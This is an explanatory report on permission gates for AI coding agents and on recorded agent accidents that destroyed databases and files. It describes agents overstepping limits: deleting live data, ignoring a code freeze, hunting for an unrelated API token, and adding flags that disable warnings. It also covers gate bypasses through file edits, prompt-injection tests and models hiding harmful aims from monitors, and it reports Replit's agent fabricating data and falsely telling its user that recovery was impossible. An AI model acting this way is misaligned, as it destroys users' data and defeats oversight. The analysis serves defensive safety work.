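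The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not destroy their own work. An engineer who knows the orders table and would have to explain its loss may well be more careful. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is still large enough to be good evidence that routine human approval is a weak safeguard, but it is less precise evidence of how weak that approval is when people are doing their own jobs.

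Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 being comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have been doing different work. The percentages describe only flagged sessions, not all use of Claude Code.

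Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, then looked for weaknesses in auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of Apollo's attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never received some of those attacks, so the improvement was not limited to examples it had studied.

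Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models without any gate, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about Codex, where Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

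### Ambiguous instructions and an 81% false-negative rate

An independent test in April gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues introduce AmPermBench, a set of 128 instructions for Claude Code in auto mode. The instructions cover four routine jobs: deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each instruction comes with a list of the items the agent may change. The same system also contains similar items, often with nearly identical names, that the agent must leave alone.

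The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected an item it should have left alone. Auto mode blocked 27 of these and allowed 115, a false-negative rate of 81%.

File edits account for part of this. The simulated systems kept their records in ordinary files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the program for deleting stored files, it edited the record directly, which had the same effect in the simulation. It was using the tool that worked, not trying to evade the gate. The agent made 93 edits like this, 51 of them unsafe, and auto mode allowed all of them without consulting the classifier.

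The classifier also performed poorly on the actions it did check. It allowed 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%). In the branch-deletion tasks, which involved no file edits, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unsafe deletions, so Anthropic's "clean up old branches" example is not a reliable guide to what happens when someone asks an agent to delete branches.

The classifier was more likely to flag a command that deleted many branches than one that deleted a single, named branch belonging to a colleague. Ji and colleagues suggest that it judged actions by their scale rather than by whether the user had authority over the target. Checking authority would have required information about who owned the branch, and auto mode withholds the results that might contain it.

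Most of auto mode's benefit disappeared when measured by completed tasks. The agent finished 29.7% of the tasks safely without a gate and 32.8% with auto mode.

### Why the figures differ so much

| Test | What the gate had to recognise | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that went beyond a request | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
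| Apollo Research, after changes to auto mode | Synthetic attacks | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | The wrong item among similar ones | 70% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | The same, including file edits | 81% |

The most important difference is that Ji and colleagues deliberately chose dangerous actions that look almost the same as harmless ones. A command that wipes a computer looks dangerous whoever runs it, but a command to cancel a colleague's job differs from a command to cancel one's own by only a few characters in the job's name. The researchers say that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary use.

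The bypass through file edits accounts for only the increase from 70% to 81%. It matters for companies that control their systems through project files, but much less for a database agent that has to send commands to a separate server.

AmPermBench's results are limited because Ji and colleagues ran each instruction once, with one model, in simulated systems. An AI model judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. They also tested auto mode as it was in April. Anthropic has since moved the classifier from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and by August it was giving the classifier more information before commands that could discard a programmer's work.

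AmPermBench is probably the closer comparison for the 9:04 deletion, because the engineer's request was vague and the agent had permission to delete some tables but not others beside them. A company that expects the 89% success rate from the study with paid testers would be relying on a test in which the dangerous commands were much easier to recognise. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even in auto mode.

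### Running the command before deciding

If the command's text reveals too little, the gate can run the command on a copy to see what it does. Wu and colleagues built a gate called Caper that works this way. It saves the state of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with no network connection, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to send data. An AI model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

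The hidden-harm tasks show how much this helps. Each dangerous task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command, so a gate could distinguish them only by what the program did.

| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | None |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| AI model that predicts the command's effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper, which observes the effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

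Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the model also blocked most of the harmless twins, which made the agent nearly unusable. Caper prevented most of the harm without this problem. The model typically took about three seconds to decide, about as long as it took without the record of effects.

Wu and colleagues were testing their own gate, partly on tasks they had designed for it. They also ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so its results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product. On the 682 tasks that another group wrote, the gap was smaller but still clear, with 6.7% ending in harm under Caper and 14.8% under auto mode.

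One Caper example closely resembles the database agent's job. A user asked an agent to update a database's structure with a standard command, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's record showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command because data had disappeared and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed.

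The same clue would have been less useful at 9:04. A job that clears out old data is supposed to make the database smaller, so the gate would have needed information about which rows were deleted. A more detailed record could include how many of the deleted rows were less than a day old.

### Undo and delay

Caper reverses a bad command before the agent continues. Other systems let the command take effect and offer a way to undo it later. Wu and colleagues tested one of these, YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of the files it changed and leaves the agent to reverse any mistakes. On the hidden-harm tasks, the agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 runs. Harm remained in 35.3% of runs, about half the rate with no gate but more than four times Caper's.

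On the other 682 tasks, YoloFS did no better than having no gate: harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS and 19.7% without a gate. Wu and colleagues attribute this to leaked passwords and keys, which nobody can recall once an agent has sent them out. Caper can't recall them either, and protects them only by cutting the network connection while it tests a command. An agent whose job is to send messages eventually needs that connection restored.

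Where undo is possible, it works well alongside a gate because the two can fail for different reasons. Let m be the share of harmful actions that the gate misses, and u the chance that somebody notices the damage while it is still reversible. Then, if the two are independent:

share of harmful actions that cause permanent loss = m × (1 − u)

Suppose the gate misses 70% of wrong deletions, as the classifier did in AmPermBench, but deleted tables go to the 30-day holding area. If there is a 95% chance that somebody notices the missing orders in that time, only 3.5% of wrong deletions become permanent. That is fewer than with a gate that has a 17% false-negative rate and no holding area. The calculation assumes that the chance of somebody noticing is the same for the deletions the gate misses as for any others. This is plausible because the customer who complains about a lost order has never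 read the command.

The company has to take the table out of use before the delay starts. If it left the table in use and scheduled the deletion for 30 days later, nobody would miss the orders until they were deleted. The only protection would be a person reading a list of scheduled deletions, and the paid testers did badly at that kind of routine approval.

Holding an outgoing message for ten minutes has the same weakness. The recipient can't complain about a message that hasn't arrived, so the delay helps only if a person or program examines the message during it. For leaks, u is close to zero once the message is sent, so nearly all the protection has to come from the gate. Anthropic's classifier is therefore meant never to approve sending secrets or code outside the company, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

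### Harm spread over several steps

A gate that checks each action separately may allow a harmful sequence because no single action in it looks harmful. Auto mode partly protects against this by giving its classifier the agent's earlier commands and treating several commands joined on one line as a single action. Caper's model also receives the session history, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still split a harmful change into harmless-looking pieces. Neither of their task sets included an attacker who tried this.

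Giving the AI model more history does not always help. In Felicia and colleagues' tests, its timing score was 52% when it read only the current step, 59% when it also read the previous five steps, and 55% when it read the whole run. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to assume that a longer record solves the problem.

Fixed limits on totals can help from the first day because they come from the task and need no baseline. For example, a company that expects its agent to remove about 10,000 old test rows can stop it at 20,000, whether the agent deletes the rows all at once or a few at a time.

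A model that deliberately hides its aims is harder to stop. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not defend against this, because the model may make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage where the gate never checks. A company can make that more difficult by putting its strictest check on the step that can't be undone. For example, if a person must sign off before any file containing customer addresses leaves the company, the gate doesn't have to work out what the previous 20 steps were for.

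## What recorded accidents with deployed agents show

In several well-known accidents, nothing checked an agent's most destructive step before it ran. The five below happened during ordinary work, not in a test like AISI's. They became news because each destroyed a lot of data at once, so they are useful for comparison with the 9:04 deletion but a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Four of the accounts originally came from the person who lost the data, two of them in Reddit posts. The fifth relies on a newspaper's unnamed sources.

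### Nine days of work before the deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-English requests. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the app's live database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies.

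Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without permission. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent still ran a database command called "db:push" and later wrote that it had "panicked". *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post for the database-software company Prisma, explains that push commands make a database match the project's code and can delete any data that no longer fits. They are meant for test databases. SaaStr had not realised that Replit kept test and live data in a single database.

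The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what happened. SaaStr writes that the agent acted after its queries came back empty, so the data may already have been missing, or the queries may have been faulty. The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature restored it. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already said that a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

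This accident did have a warning sign. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which follows Lemkin's posts day by day, reports that he had complained before the deletion that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and false reports. One case can't show that an agent that fabricates data is likely to delete it, but such behavior was a good reason to remove the agent's access to live systems or data.

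Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's later documentation, the service also flags anything that could remove data and lets the user try the app on an altered copy of the database before a change reaches the live one.

### The token at PocketOS

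PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, describes an accident there on April 24, 2026. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. It found a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

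The agent needed permission to delete the Railway volume, so it searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the volume with a single command. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups with it, so both were lost. The widely reported nine seconds cover only the deletion, not the agent's earlier work.

Crane and Railway, who both had direct knowledge of the accident, say the agent used a Railway API token. The command they published also went to Railway's own address. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) instead describes an Amazon Web Services key and a separate search for the backups. That version is almost certainly wrong. It comes from an article built around an interview with the chief executive of AppViewX, which sells software for managing such keys.

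The two companies disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane, who created it to manage web addresses, says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to get.

Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Customers had spent Saturday morning at rental counters that had no records of their bookings. The data was back by Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said publicly that the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. The deletion was therefore reversible, but restoring the data couldn't undo that weekend's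 disruption.

Railway already had a holding period like the one that could have saved the database agent's orders table. A customer who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older method the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that method and to the deletion of backups.

### A live database in place of a disposable one

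The July 2026 accident is the most similar to the 9:04 deletion. A developer who tried Claude Code after hearing a lot about it wrote on Reddit that it wiped the project's database within ten minutes. The developer added that older models had worked on the same project without doing this. The AI Incident Database reproduces the post in *Incident 1676* (2026).

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent created temporary files and ran several commands with Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. It then ran "prisma migrate diff", which works out what changes a database needs.

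To plan those changes, older versions of Prisma replay the project's past changes in a disposable second database, called a shadow database. Madden explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without prompting for confirmation, because it is supposed to contain nothing of value. The agent had given the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped the live database and began rebuilding it from an out-of-date list of changes.

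All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared because the old list didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The damage was fairly small because backups and other sources supplied most of the missing content, and it was a personal project.

Prisma had already started refusing to run its most destructive commands for agents until a person consented. Madden concludes that such blocks are not enough, and says that Prisma 8 has no shadow database to confuse with a real one. Madden is promoting a product, but the accident supports that conclusion about blocks, because even a careful person might have approved a command whose name suggests a harmless comparison.

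### 48,218 files and a television season

In September 2026 another developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that has since been deleted, so the report is hard to check.

*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French news article, attributes the deletion to a clean-up script that the agent wrote and that failed to recognise certain Windows links. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies the links as junctions, which make a folder stored in one place appear to be inside another. This cause is plausible because a script that treats a junction as an ordinary folder can follow it and delete the real files at the other end.

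The deletion also damaged the project's local history in Git, a version-control program. Antipov (2026) likewise reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that data that could have helped undo the changes was lost with the files. Auto mode exempts edits inside a project on the assumption that version control can reverse them, which is no longer true once an agent has also deleted the version history.

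The television case is the least certain. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reports that the Swedish edition of *The Challenge* lost its finished season. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

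The two versions may conflict less than they seem to, since giving an agent too much access is also a human error. But without a public log, outsiders can't confirm whether an agent issued the command. Everyone seems to agree that the backup failed and that the raw footage survived, so the editors could re-edit the whole season.

### Only one agent was clearly new

An agent with no track record is the starting point for this whole subject, so it matters how many of the agents had none.

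| Accident | Was the model, deployment or session new? | What came before the harm? | Could the data be restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The deployment was nine days old. The model was probably familiar too, and the session is unclear. | More than 100 hours of work | Yes, with the rollback feature |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The deployment was probably not new, because it already had its own project rules. The model and session are unclear. | At least a failed credential and a search for a token | Yes, about two days later |
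| Live database used as a disposable one, July 2026 | All three were apparently new to the project. | Temporary files and several database commands, all within ten minutes | Mostly |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Unclear | At least the writing of a clean-up script | Not from the local history, which was damaged |
| Television season, reported October 2026 | Unclear, as is whether an agent did it | Unknown | No, but the raw footage survived |

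None of these accidents is known to have been caused by an agent's first action. The July agent came closest, but it had already created files and run other commands. It was also the only agent that was clearly new to its job. Replit's agent was familiar, but the code freeze put it in an unfamiliar situation. The same was probably true of PocketOS's agent, because a credential had unexpectedly failed.

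Two clear cases and one probable one are too few to show whether new agents are more dangerous than familiar ones. They do show that an agent can cause an accident after nine days of work, as in the Replit case, as well as after ten minutes, so a company that worries only about an agent's first morning would have missed the Replit accident.

The accidents more clearly share a mistake about what the agent was changing. In July the agent changed a live database instead of a disposable one. At PocketOS, the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The September script apparently followed links out of the folder it was cleaning. At SaaStr the people were mistaken too, because they thought test and live data were separate. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar accident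 in August 2026, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup.

An agent can make this sort of mistake on any new target, however long it has been in use. Its model can also change without anyone deciding to replace it. In another August case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a safety system automatically switched the model to Opus 4.8 before the deletion. The switch may have contributed to the deletion.

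### What might have stopped each accident

Nobody has rerun these accidents with better protections, so every entry in this table is a judgement.

| Accident | A baseline | A test before deployment | Narrower access | An action gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Unlikely, because database commands were probably routine by then | Possibly, if it included a code freeze | Yes, if the agent couldn't change live data | Probably, with a rule against any database change during the freeze |
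| PocketOS | Not one for the agent, but possibly one for the token | Unlikely, unless the test environment also contained a stray token | Yes, with a token that could only manage web addresses | Probably, if it covered commands sent to Railway |
| Live database used as a disposable one | No, because there was no history | Possibly, if the agent had made the same mistake on a copy | Yes, with a separate database to work on | Only if it checked which database the command would wipe |
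| 48,218 files | Unlikely to react in time | Possibly, on a copy with the same links | Yes, if the restriction also applied to files reached through links | Partly, with a limit on the number of deletions |
| Television season | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if an agent did it and could only read the finished episodes | Probably, if an agent did it and the gate protected finished episodes |

A baseline of the agent's normal behavior works poorly in all of these accidents. Replit's agent had worked for only nine days, and AWS recommends two to four weeks for learning a baseline. Even a complete baseline would probably have included many harmless database changes, since the agent was building an app.

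A baseline for the PocketOS token might have been more useful. If the token had only ever managed web addresses, a request to delete a storage volume would have stood out no matter who sent it, though the monitor would still have had to hold the request until somebody reviewed it. Once a company knows that a token is for web addresses, restricting it to that use is simpler than monitoring it for other uses.

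The agent's search for a token was a better warning than anything in its past. The search came before the harm, as some human saboteurs' preparations do, and a gate could have stopped the agent at that point because a staging job has no obvious need for a credential from an unrelated file.

Narrower access looks best in every row, partly because hindsight makes it easy to identify the permission that mattered. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if anyone had known what it could do. Restrictions can also prevent an agent from doing the job it was given. The developer in July wanted the agent to repair the database's structure, which it couldn't have done with read-only permission. It could have done the work on a separate copy, with one extra step to move the finished changes across.

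Written instructions were much less effective. Replit's agent ignored repeated warnings. PocketOS had given its agent rules against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but the agent broke them and then quoted them when explaining what it had done. Crane argues that such rules are only advice, and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits. Both accidents are consistent with this argument, although nobody knows how many other deletions the same instructions had prevented.

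Requiring confirmation reliably stops an agent only if the agent can't supply the confirmation itself. Madden describes an agent that was asked to change one field and deleted 87 tables. The tool had warned about data loss, but such warnings name the option that turns them off, and an agent trying to finish its task can add that option.

The September accident is a good case for fixed limits. The script deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 per second. A limit of 1,000 deletions would have stopped it after about two seconds, with about 2% of those files gone. The limit would have worked without any check for Windows junctions, but somebody would have had to set it low enough to limit the damage and high enough to allow ordinary clean-up work. A gate that checked only the script might well have missed the fault, since the agent that wrote the script had missed it too.

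### What 7,246 incident records can add

Larger collections can show whether these five accidents are typical of what people report. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and sorted them, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

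Their categories suggest that deletion is the most commonly reported kind of damage:

| Type of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Damage that was not immediately visible, such as invented records | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial losses | 19 |

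The category counts add up to 218, not 188. Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference, but some cases may belong to two categories. The collection also includes systems other than agents that run commands for a company, such as robotaxis that stopped in traffic.

Halamish and Tokarev write that coding agents without a confirmation step caused the great majority of the deletions. This matches the five accidents, but it is to be expected anyway, because programmers use these agents heavily and often post about them online. The collection also contains gradual harms that a monitor could have interrupted. One agent kept retrying a failed task and ran up a $4,200 bill in three hours. A spending limit could have stopped it sooner without any baseline.

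Leaks are probably under-reported. A developer notices a deleted database within minutes, but a company may never learn that its agent printed a password in the wrong place, and has little reason to announce it if it does. The 22 exposures therefore don't show that leaks are a third as common as deletions.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series about the problem that the company's new product, Agent Guardian, is meant to address. Cyera chose what counted as an incident and benefits commercially if the number looks alarming, though this doesn't make the cases false.

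The growth in cases may also reflect wider use of agents. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, around the time that many companies adopted coding agents. Nobody has counted the sessions in which agents did no harm, so these figures can't be used to calculate an accident rate. If reports rose sixfold while sessions rose tenfold, the share of sessions ending in a reported accident would have fallen by 40%. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions doesn't include the number of harmless sessions either.

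Incident databases also preserve errors from early reports. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. A month after the recovery, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some data. Both accounts probably relied on reports from the first two days.

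Counting entries in the AI Incident Database can understate the number of accidents, because the database groups later accidents under the first one reported if they have the same causes, harms and AI system. If ten copies of an agent shared one fault, their accidents could appear as a single incident. Entries can also have unreliable details. The entry for the July accident relies on the Reddit post and two blogs, one of which dates the accident to early August, after Antipov had already reported it.

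### Mostly mistakes

In the published accounts, the four accidents that clearly involved an agent look like honest mistakes or overeager attempts to finish a task. None of the accounts contains evidence of prompt injection. Replit's agent is the hardest to classify because it fabricated data and made false statements about recovery. SaaStr called this lying, but also reported that the agent had no access to the documentation that would have corrected it.

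This does not show that deliberate harm is rare. Halamish and Tokarev selected their 188 cases partly because no outside attacker was involved, so the cases cannot show how often attackers are involved. People also notice sudden deletions more easily than other accidents. An agent with a harmful aim might copy data without deleting anything, or wait until nobody was checking its work. The agent in July stopped and reported what it had done, which is one reason its accident is on record.
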